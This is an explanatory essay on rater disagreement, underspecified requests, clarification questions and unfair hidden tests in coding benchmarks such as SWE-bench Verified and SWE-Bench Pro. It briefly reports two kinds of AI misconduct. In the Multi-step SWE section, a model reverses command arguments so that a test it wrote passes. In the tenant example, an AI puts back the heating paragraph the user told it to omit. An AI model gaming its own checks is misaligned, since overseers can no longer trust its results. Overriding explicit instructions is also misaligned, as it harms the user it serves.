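In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) treat disagreement between raters as information about the sentence being labeled. They asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expressed. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about another, which said that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. That sentence implies that antibiotics treat typhus but doesn't say so, and the disagreement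 was a sign of this. Aroyo and Welty also argue that detailed guidelines can raise agreement by forcing people to make choices they don't believe in.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible, as distinct from errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right, and urges researchers to publish every rater's labels along with any single answer they derive. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and found that treating disagreement as noise was still so common that they called it a "consensus trap".

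The case for keeping individual labels is strong, but Aroyo and Welty overstate it when they write that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their own method marks workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with others, which makes sense only if some answers are wrong. Annotators in the *VariErr NLI* study also withdrew about one in nine of their own labels.

Pressing for agreement can also lead to a poor rating scheme. Kraus and Kroll recount that a UCLA project classifying television programs by violence achieved high agreement, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

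Kraus and Kroll propose handling disagreement differently depending on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so researchers should correct any disagreement. Identifying sexist language draws on people's beliefs and experience, so researchers should preserve the disagreement. This approach works less well for the tenant's letter when raters disagree about what she wanted. A vote could settle on a reading she would reject, and keeping every verdict might preserve her reading without showing which one it was.

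### How much ambiguity explains

Ambiguity may explain roughly 31% of the disagreements in the HealthBench subset with classified prompts. Physicians disagreed on about 1,640 cases in that subset, and would have disagreed on about 510 fewer if they had split on ambiguous prompts only as often as on clear ones. This estimate may be too high because it attributes the whole difference to ambiguity. It could also be too low, because the classification applies to whole prompts and may miss ambiguity that affects only one criterion.

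Zhang and colleagues listed an underspecified request as a cause in 20% to 22% of disputed comparisons. In GDPval, underspecified tasks could account for at most a little over a quarter of the professionals' disagreement. These studies measure different things, but together they suggest ambiguous requests cause between a fifth and a third of disagreement.

In that estimate, a request is ambiguous only if it has two or more distinct readings. If every unstated preference about length or format also made a request ambiguous, the share of ambiguous requests in the comparison data could be well over half.

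Most disagreement remains unexplained under the narrow definition. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of the HealthBench cases whose prompts had no recorded uncertainty, and none of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested predicts those disagreements well. If the disagreements are mistakes, each case has a correct verdict that a more careful reading would find, but careful reading wouldn't resolve disagreements that come from different standards of care. Having the same physicians judge the same cases again would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has done this for HealthBench.

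## What happens when a request leaves something out?

An underspecified request leaves out something needed to fulfil it correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe such a prompt as one for which "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". Every request leaves things out, but most omissions are harmless because only one way of filling the gap makes sense.

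Suppose the secretary of a tennis club sends an AI the membership list with the message "Clean up this spreadsheet." The list has dates in two formats, two rows for a J. Patel with different phone numbers, eleven members marked "left", and an empty column headed "Notes". She could mean any of these things, or several at once:

| What she might mean | What the AI would change | Fact that would decide it | Who knows |
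|---|---|---|---|
| Make it easier to read | Fonts, column widths, date formats | Whether she cares about more than appearance | The secretary |
| Remove duplicates | One of the two J. Patel rows | Whether there are two J. Patels | The secretary, or the Patels |
| Remove old entries | The eleven departed members | Whether the club must keep their records | The treasurer |
| Drop unused columns | The "Notes" column | Whether a formula or another program uses it | Anyone who inspects the file, at least for formulas |

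The last column affects what the AI can do about each gap. It can look for formulas itself, but it has to ask the secretary whether there are two J. Patels. Asking her about the records may not help, because she may not know that the club has a rule.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in a request by whether they concern the goal, the context or the constraints on how to do the task, and by whether the wording is ambiguous or the information is missing. "Clean up" is an ambiguous goal, and the record-keeping rule the secretary didn't mention is a missing constraint.

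### Four responses and how a judge would score them

The AI can guess silently, guess and state its assumption, offer several readings, or ask. Suppose a rule does require the club to keep its records of departed members. The table compares a judge who sees only the request with a judge who also knows about that rule.

| Response | Judge who sees only the request | Judge who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
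| Deletes the eleven rows and returns the file | Pass | Fail |
| Deletes them and says so | Pass | Fail, though the secretary can object at once |
| Returns two versions, with and without the rows | Pass, perhaps with a complaint about clutter | Pass, if offering the right version is enough |
| Asks whether to delete them | Fail if the judge expects a finished file | Pass if the judge accepts a question as a response |

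The silent guess followed the request as written but broke a rule the secretary never wrote down. Two raters who don't know the rule may also fill the gap differently, as physicians probably did with health questions that lacked context.

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark that works like the second judge. They took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and made six versions of each, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four different agent programs, attempted every version three times. The scoring programs applied the original instructions, including any the agent had not received. In a scheduling task, for example, one version dropped a restriction on what the agent could access, but the scoring program still enforced it.

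When the constraints were unclear or missing, agents finished the task almost as often as with full instructions (2.1 points less), but the share of runs that obeyed all the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Counting those runs as failures is reasonable if the question is whether the requester would be happy with what happened, but it is a poor measure of instruction following, because nobody had clearly given the agents those instructions. The agents are still partly to blame, since a careful agent might follow some of the rules unprompted, such as staying away from stored credentials.

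Completion fell by 57.2 points when goals were missing or ambiguous, partly because some agents stopped to ask what was wanted. Nobody answered them, so their tasks counted as incomplete. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that stopping can be the right thing to do.

### How often models fill the gap correctly

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. They checked the responses against all 20, mostly with automated judges that agreed with people 95.6% of the time on a sample.

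Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. They did much better on format requirements (70.7%), such as avoiding special characters, than on requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as warning a traveler about the weather. These models are old now, and o3-mini, the strongest of them, did best, so current models probably do better still.

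Models sometimes got worse at guessing unstated requirements after an update. When a developer moved to a newer version of the same model, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A company that had been getting skimmable text without asking for it could lose it after such an update, and a judge who worked only from the prompt wouldn't notice.

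Stating every requirement in a prompt can also make models follow each one less reliably. Models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but GPT-4o's rate was only 85.0% when a prompt stated 19 at once.

The list of requirements was a matter of opinion. Three annotators picked the ones they thought important, and Yang and colleagues kept any that at least one annotator had picked, because people have different priorities. The 41.1% therefore measures how often models satisfy requirements that someone thought important, which may not be the ones that matter to the person making the request.

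A missing detail is harder to guess when it is the subject of the request. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They removed details from research questions and scored the answers against the complete questions. When they removed every kind of detail, the average score of one agent, DR Tulu, fell from 0.79 to 0.29 on a set of scholarly questions. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When they left out the tonsillectomy, the answer was mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score halved.

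The citations were as accurate as before, so a judge who checked only whether the sources supported the claims would have passed a response that answered the wrong question.

In 74% to 93% of runs on the same scholarly questions, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. DR Tulu asked for clarification in 0.2% of runs, Tongyi-DR in 1.2% and GPT-5.4 in 18.1%. In the remaining runs, the agents stated an assumption and carried on.

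Stating an assumption didn't improve the score. In three of four comparisons, answers that stated one lost more than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap, perhaps because agents notice only the worst gaps. The scoring also treated a wrong assumption as equally wrong whether or not the agent stated it. Stating it helps later, when the secretary reads "I deleted eleven departed members" and tells the AI to put them back.

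### Consistent answers to unclear requests

If a request can be read in several ways, an AI might give different answers when asked repeatedly. Several research groups have built tools on this idea. These tools have a model write a program many times, run all the versions on the same inputs, and treat differences in their behavior as a sign that the request was unclear.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the assumption that underspecified requests lead to inconsistent output, using a set of short Python exercises called MBPP. They took versions of 378 exercises that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and drew ten programs per exercise from each of three models. A model's ten programs all behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the type of flaw. The researchers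 call this semantic collapse.

Collapse is harmless if the model settles on what the requester wanted. But on 23% to 55% of the flawed exercises, all ten programs behaved identically and failed the tests. The same happened on about 10% of the original exercises, some of which were already unclear. One original exercise was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number, while the tests required the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, so failing the tests here means only that the model's reading differed from the exercise writer's.

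Ten samples can also miss differences in behavior. If a new program has a chance $\epsilon$ of behaving differently, the chance that ten in a row look the same is $(1-\epsilon)^{10}$, which is still about 5% when $\epsilon$ is 0.26. So ten programs that behave the same can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a one-in-four chance that the next would differ. Ruling out even a 1% chance would take about 300 samples per exercise. With 25 samples, the share of collapsed exercises did fall, to between 23.8% and 61.6%.

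Differences between answers are still a useful warning, because the flawed exercises produced more varied programs on average. But identical answers don't show that the request was clear, just as agreement between raters doesn't show that they read it correctly.

Collapse also limits tools that decide when to ask a question. In one simulation, GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten programs for each exercise and asked a question only when they differed. Another model that knew the intended program answered. The pass rate on ambiguous exercises rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% on the original exercises. On 23.0% of the ambiguous exercises, GPT-4.1-mini returned a wrong program without asking because all ten attempts had made the same mistake.

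### How much questions help

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared guessing with asking on 500 software bug reports from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing much of the detail. Each model then worked in three settings: with the full report, with the short report and no chance to ask questions, and with the short report and an instruction to ask questions. GPT-4o played the user, answering only from the full report and replying that it didn't have the information if the answer wasn't there.

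Asking questions raised the share of bugs fixed by up to 74% compared with working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

Those gains came when the instructions forced models to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when they needed to ask, by giving them a mix of short and full reports. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on about 56% of the short reports and 8% of the full ones. When told that questions were critical to success, it did so on about 82% and 3%. With the second prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on about 94% of the short reports and 93% of the full ones, so whether it asked barely depended on whether anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions.

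The better models also chose their questions well. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug wouldn't know, which is like asking the tennis club's secretary which text encoding her file uses.

Later research has improved on this. The system in *Ask or Assume* has one part to spot missing information and another to write the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fixed 69.40% of the bugs in an underspecified version of the same benchmark, significantly more than a single agent. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a model trained to judge when a question is worthwhile. The model asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, including clear ones.

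Models without such training still ask too few questions, and often ask about the wrong thing. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave requirements unstated when they want information. On these information-seeking tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the 609 questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. When runs of the same task were compared, four models scored higher in the runs where they asked a question, and five scored lower.

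The simulated users caused part of the problem, since 9% of their answers contradicted the task. Real people do that too, but the users in most of these studies are models that have the full specification and answer patiently. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people, so the gains from asking are probably smaller in practice.

A model that asks for missing information may still use the answer poorly. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models their instructions one piece at a time and had a separate detector decide when the models should ask the user a question. Results with this detector came within 0.08 of those with a perfect detector, which always knew when information was missing. Yet the questions it prompted didn't reliably lead to better final answers than letting the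 models carry on as usual. Most of the remaining loss came from how the models used what the user told them.

Huang and colleagues estimate what questions could achieve at best. They take the runs in which an agent asked and replace each result with the same agent's average under full instructions. The estimated gain in success is

$$g = \mathrm{E}\left[\,C\,(F - J)\,\right]$$

where $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $F$ is its average success with full instructions, and $J$ is 1 if it succeeded in the run and 0 if it failed. An agent that never asks gains nothing, however bad its guesses. By this estimate, asking would mostly rescue unfinished work and leave most broken constraints as they were. An agent that doesn't know what to deliver has a reason to stop. One that has never heard of the club's rule on records just deletes the rows.

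### Answers that list the readings

An AI can answer every plausible reading of a request at once, without waiting for the user to clarify. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to do this and to label each answer with the reading it assumes. In one of their examples, a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model writes a query for each reading.

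In training, the model earned more reward for covering all the accepted answers to an ambiguous question and lost reward for adding spurious answers to a clear one. It covered every accepted answer for 74.1% of the ambiguous database requests. On a second data set, of questions about a passage of text, it listed too many answers, and only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions matched the accepted one. Saparina and Lapata argue that where safety is at stake, extra readings are better than a wrong guess that doesn't mention other readings. But someone who asked for a spreadsheet may find it more work to open five versions of the file than to answer one question.

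Three annotators judged whether each stated reading supported the answer beside it, using 80 pairs from the passages and 92 from the database requests. They said yes 90.0% of the time for the passages and 91.7% for the database requests, and all three agreed on 81.0% and 84.0% of pairs, respectively. Kappa was about 0.3 for both sets. Saparina and Lapata attribute the low kappa to the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be low despite high agreement when most labels are the same. They also report Gwet's AC1, which was 0.84 and 0.87. Still, the figures imply that when one annotator rejected a pair, a second annotator rejected it only about a third of the time.

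They also weren't judging whether anyone would have meant the reading. A far-fetched reading with a matching answer would pass.

Models have to detect when to list possible readings, as well as when to ask for clarification. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. Prompting the models and adjusting their internal activity made them ask or list far more often, but they also did so for clear questions and handled only 59.0% of questions appropriately. A classifier that first predicted whether a question was ambiguous raised this to 77.0%.

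Two annotators agreed on 97% of responses about whether the model had asked a relevant question, and on 91% about whether it had answered for several people in the picture. Whether the model should have done either is harder to judge than whether it did, and depends on the request.

### When a question is worth it

A question takes the requester's time and delays the work. A wrong guess costs whatever it takes to notice and repair. If $p$ is the chance that the AI guesses right, $w$ the cost of a wrong guess and $q$ the cost of a question that settles the matter, asking is worth it when

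$$(1 - p)\,w > q$$

If a reply takes the secretary one minute and repairing a wrong guess takes twenty, the AI should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If only 24% of questions uncover the missing requirement, as in *PersonaCUABench*, the threshold rises to about 21%, so an AI that asks poor questions should guess more often. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that excess questions can fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

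Some wrong guesses do more harm than others, even within a single request. Changing the date format is easy to undo, so the AI should do it and say so. Deleting the only copy of the club's records is hard to undo, which justifies asking first even if the AI is fairly sure. Often the AI can reduce the possible harm instead of asking, for example by moving the eleven departed members to a second sheet.

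All of this assumes that the person making the request knows what they want. Wen, Dong and colleagues asked three junior researchers to put questions from their own work to a research agent and to revise any question whose answer disappointed them. The researchers added missing information to 176 of the 203 questions they revised, most often a limit on time, place or subject. The 203 include only questions whose first answer disappointed, so they don't show how common underspecified requests are. The study also doesn't show whether the researchers knew the missing detail all along or settled on it after reading the answer.

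The two cases call for different responses. A researcher who forgot to mention a time period could have answered a question about it, but one who hadn't thought about the period until an answer covered the wrong decades might not have known what to say. If the secretary is like the second researcher, a tidied copy with a note of what changed will help her more than a list of questions. Until she has seen the copy, she can't tell a judge whether it is what she wanted.

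## Can hidden tests settle what a coding request meant?

Programmers check code by running it, so a coding request can look as checkable as a word limit. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark built on that idea. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue.

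A program then checks the patch with tests that the model never sees, and the patch must pass all of them. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix, so passing them should show that the patch resolved the issue. The rest pass both before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else.

Hidden tests work well when they match the issue. One issue reported that a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The test checks that the function handles that input, and any correct fix would pass.

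The person who made the request usually didn't write the hidden tests. A developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix. For example, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored a setting called `copy`, and ended by asking "Is there anything I am missing?" The developers decided to retire the setting. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the test passes only if the code shows a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model can't see. A patch that made `copy` work instead would fail.

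### Three reviewers for each problem

To remove such problems, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. A rating of 2 or 3 on either scale meant the problem was unfit to use. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a problem. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new set had a larger share of easy problems.

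The reviewers often disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha from the ratings that OpenAI released. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives counts of the problems on which all three reviewers agreed, and the other figures in the table follow from those counts.

| | Is the issue underspecified? | Might the tests reject valid fixes? |
|---|---|---|
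| At least one reviewer said yes | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| All three said yes | 4% | 19% |
| All three gave the same answer | 65% | 58% |
| Two reviewers matched, on average | 77% | 72% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.41 |

At least one of the three reviewers called the issue underspecified in about 650 problems, but all three did so in only 61. OpenAI dropped a problem if even one reviewer objected, because that reviewer might have noticed something the others missed. The rule makes sense if that is what happened, but if reviewers just had different standards, it threw out many issues that most of them found clear.

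There is evidence that reviewers miss things. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that two people reread the roughly 660 problems whose tests all three reviewers had approved. Of these, 148 were discarded, either because the test required an exact error message that the issue didn't state or because the two rereaders couldn't agree.

Oliva and colleagues repeated the exercise themselves, with seven researchers rating 840 problems from another collection. Alpha never reached 0.67, their minimum for usable labels, and they concluded that both questions are inherently subjective. But their results suggest that some of the disagreement came from not knowing the projects well enough. They agreed more about tests in a week when many problems came from a project they had already studied, and least in a week spent on a project they knew too little about.

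### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best models were solving about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, and progress had slowed. To find out whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limits, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team checked every fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests, the description or both.

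In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the code that the issue didn't specify. One user wanted pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to show the types that programmers write next to their variables. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports a function by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws correct diagrams using a function with another name fails because the test file can't load.

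In a further 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. SymPy has a function that solves equations of the form

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

which means finding numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The issue pointed out that the function missed the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developers' fix resolved three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model received only this one. Models often added the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining 5.1% of problems had faults of other kinds.

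OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% figure overstates how common such faults are in the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be flawed. That is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group, had been confident about.

OpenAI later renamed the two main faults from "narrow" and "wide" tests to "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The second change places the fault in the request instead of the tests. Both "wide tests" and "underspecified prompt" fit the SymPy problem, because someone could repair it either by deleting the tests for the other two issues or by adding those issues to the description. The two repairs would produce different requests, and the choice between them depends on whether the benchmark is meant to reproduce the user's report or the developers' whole fix.

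Passing an unfair test doesn't show that a model understood the request. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

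### How many correct patches fail

An audit of the tests doesn't show how many correct patches they rejected. Aggarwal and Hu (2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*) estimated this for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They first asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a competent developer who had seen only the request could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. Both models answered yes for 23% of the problems. On a separate set of problems with known answers, the two models together caught 89% of the unfair tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

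The 30 best systems solved 31% of the flagged problems on average and 88% of the others. To check whether the flagged problems were just harder, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. One Django issue, for instance, was about a date field that crashed when someone entered an enormous year. The original test accepted only the output "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify an output. With the looser tests, 61% of the failed patches passed.

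A looser test lets more patches through even if the original was fair. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these patches came from five problems. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related one. The 61% therefore probably includes some incorrect patches and is best read as an upper limit. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges as well as the editor of the tests, so the editing was not an independent check. Still, the gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the flagged tests were rejecting correct work.

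If all the rescued patches counted, 28 of the 30 systems would change rank on the leaderboard. Tests can also be too lenient. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) rejected about 20% of the top systems' patches that the original tests had accepted.

### What project maintainers accept

Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project adopts. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 265 AI-written patches that had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches. Those patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so current models may do better.

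The maintainers rejected some patches for bugs or for breaking other code, which the tests would ideally have caught. They rejected others because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Issues rarely include these expectations, but a developer on the project would know to follow them.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. Aggarwal and Hu's 61% is much higher, but they counted only patches from the strongest systems, for problems whose tests already looked unfair. As systems improve, they solve most of the fair problems, so unfair ones make up a larger share of their failures. The same tests therefore become less useful for measuring better models.

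### Adding the tests' requirements to the request

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the mismatch by expanding the request. Their benchmark has 1,865 problems, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where necessary, they also named the functions and classes that the tests expect. One problem asks for Google Books as a backup source of data for Open Library, an online catalogue. The added requirements specify that a function called `stage_from_google_books` must do this, and that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one result.

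Without the requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to tests that reject valid alternatives. That probably explains part of the drop, but the requirements also tell the model what to build, so removing them would make the problems harder even with perfect tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that added requirements reduce ambiguity but also change the task. A model that solves the expanded version has shown that it can follow a specification, which is a different skill from working out what a user's bug report requires.

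The mismatch survived anyway. The best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited them, as it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 problems. OpenAI had two groups review these:

- AI agents that could run the code investigated each problem several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken problems, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
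- Five engineers reviewed each problem, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken problems, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Reviewers found overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, descriptions that pointed models toward the wrong behavior, and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter hadn't flagged.

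A model can pass some "broken" problems. If 34.1% of the benchmark is broken and a model passes 80.3%, at least 14.4% of the benchmark must be broken problems that it passed. Overly lenient tests can't explain all of these passes, because the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. In the rest, the model must have satisfied a test that engineers considered unfair or solved the problem despite a faulty description. It might have inferred the missing detail from the surrounding code, guessed it, or remembered the original fix.

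### One source for the request and its tests

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) try to prevent the mismatch in *Multi-step SWE* by deriving the instruction and the tests from the same material. Each of their 69 tasks consists of 5 to 15 requests that build on one another. The target for each request comes from material that predates the benchmark, such as a programming language's specification, a project's release notes or the behavior of an older program. The model receives this material or a reference to it, and the tests come from it too wherever possible. In one task, the model has to update an interpreter for the Lua language to version 5.4, and the tests are based on Lua's official test suite.

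The tests also check a program only from the outside, for example through its command line, so the names of its internal functions don't matter. This rules out the fault in the pyreverse problem. Experienced engineers reviewed each task twice, and in the second round they compared every instruction with its tests. Zeng, Liu and Lin accept that some ambiguous requirements may remain.

A shared source makes it much easier to tell who made a mistake. In a task about mail servers, one model reversed the order of two arguments in a command so that its program would pass a test the model had written. The published standard for that command, which was in the model's workspace, gave the opposite order, so anyone who doubts the verdict can look it up.

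Like most people who report bugs, the scikit-learn user had no specification to cite. Choosing only requests that have one is much like IFEval's choice to include only instructions that a short program can check. This makes the verdicts more trustworthy but leaves out the requests whose meaning is in doubt.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Maintainers of open-source projects write the grading criteria, partly because Cognition, which sells a coding agent, wants to measure whether models infer what users intend and respect unstated constraints. This is closer to real work, but scores depend on what particular maintainers expect, and maintainers can disagree even about code their own project has adopted. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, makes a more modest proposal, that leaderboards publish the hidden requirements their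 tests assume.

Publishing the hidden tests would let readers compare them with the request, as the engineers in these audits did. In the clearest cases, the issue's wording was enough to show that a test demanded too much, so the request did set a standard independent of the test. That standard may still allow several fixes, and a test written around one of them can consistently reject the others. In the scikit-learn case, the test gives the same result every time, but it enforces the developers' decision to retire `copy`, and the user's report supports making the setting work at least as much as it supports retiring it.

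## Should a response be judged by the words of the request or by what the person meant?

The hidden test for the scikit-learn issue enforced a decision that the user who reported the problem had no part in. Judges without hidden tests have only the request and its context, and they can assess a response by literal compliance or by inferred intent. Literal compliance means doing what the words of the request say. Inferred intent is what the requester most likely meant, based on the words and the context. The automated judge that accepted a definition of "belief" in reply to "Explain a belief" was judging by the words, while the researchers who rejected it were judging by what they had meant.

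The two standards usually give the same verdict. The table shows one request where they do and two where they don't, from the tennis club's secretary and the tenant.

| Request | Response | By the words | By inferred intent | The requester's own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sort the members by surname" | Sorts them by surname | Pass | Pass | Fine |
| "Delete every row that isn't a current member" | Deletes the eleven departed members and the row of column headings | Pass | Fail | The headings should have stayed |
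| "Write a persuasive letter asking my landlord to lower the rent. Leave out the heating" | Adds a paragraph on the broken heating | Fail | Pass, if the judge thinks she wants to persuade him above all | The heating should have stayed out |

A row of headings isn't a current member, so deleting it obeys the secretary's words, and nobody would thank the AI for it.

In the tenant's case, by contrast, the AI didn't know that she had settled a dispute about the heating last month and promised her landlord not to raise it again. It inferred that she wanted to persuade him and that the heating was her best argument, and concluded that she would be glad to see it used. A judge who reasons the same way will pass the letter.

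Inferred intent is someone's estimate of what a person meant, and here the tenant's words were a better guide to her meaning than that estimate.

### How hearers get beyond the words

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) how people understand more than a speaker says. Hearers assume the speaker is cooperating. They expect her to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, to have grounds for what she says, to keep to the point and to be clear. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be pointless if the garage were shut, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

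Similarly, the secretary didn't add "but keep the headings" because a cooperative reader would keep them without being told.

Grice also noted that a speaker can cancel an implicature. The passer-by can add "but it may be closed" without contradicting himself. The tenant's request for a persuasive letter suggests that she wants her best arguments in it, but "Leave out the heating" cancels that suggestion for the heating argument. So Grice's account doesn't support the AI's decision to put the heating back. On his view, hearers fill in what a speaker left unsaid, but they start by assuming she had a reason for what she did say.

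Implicatures also depend on knowledge that speaker and hearer share. The passer-by and the driver both know what garages sell. A rater who has never met the tenant shares much less knowledge with her and will miss some implicatures that a friend would catch.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have argued over the same choice for much longer, partly because nobody can ask a legislature what it meant about a case it never considered. In a 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*, H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In those cases, a judge can't deduce the answer from the word and has to decide what the rule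 ought to cover.

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied that purpose matters in core cases too. Suppose local patriots want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is a vehicle on any definition, but it isn't obvious that the rule keeps it out. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. Read literally, it forbids a passenger from nodding off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a late train, but not a man from settling on a bench with a blanket and pillow, as long as he hasn't fallen asleep yet.

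Both kinds of case occur in requests to an AI. "Clean up this spreadsheet" is in the penumbra because the words fit several different jobs. The column headings are like Fuller's truck because the words of the request clearly cover them but its purpose does not. A program that checks instructions can't detect this mismatch, and a rater who judges only by the words will disregard it.

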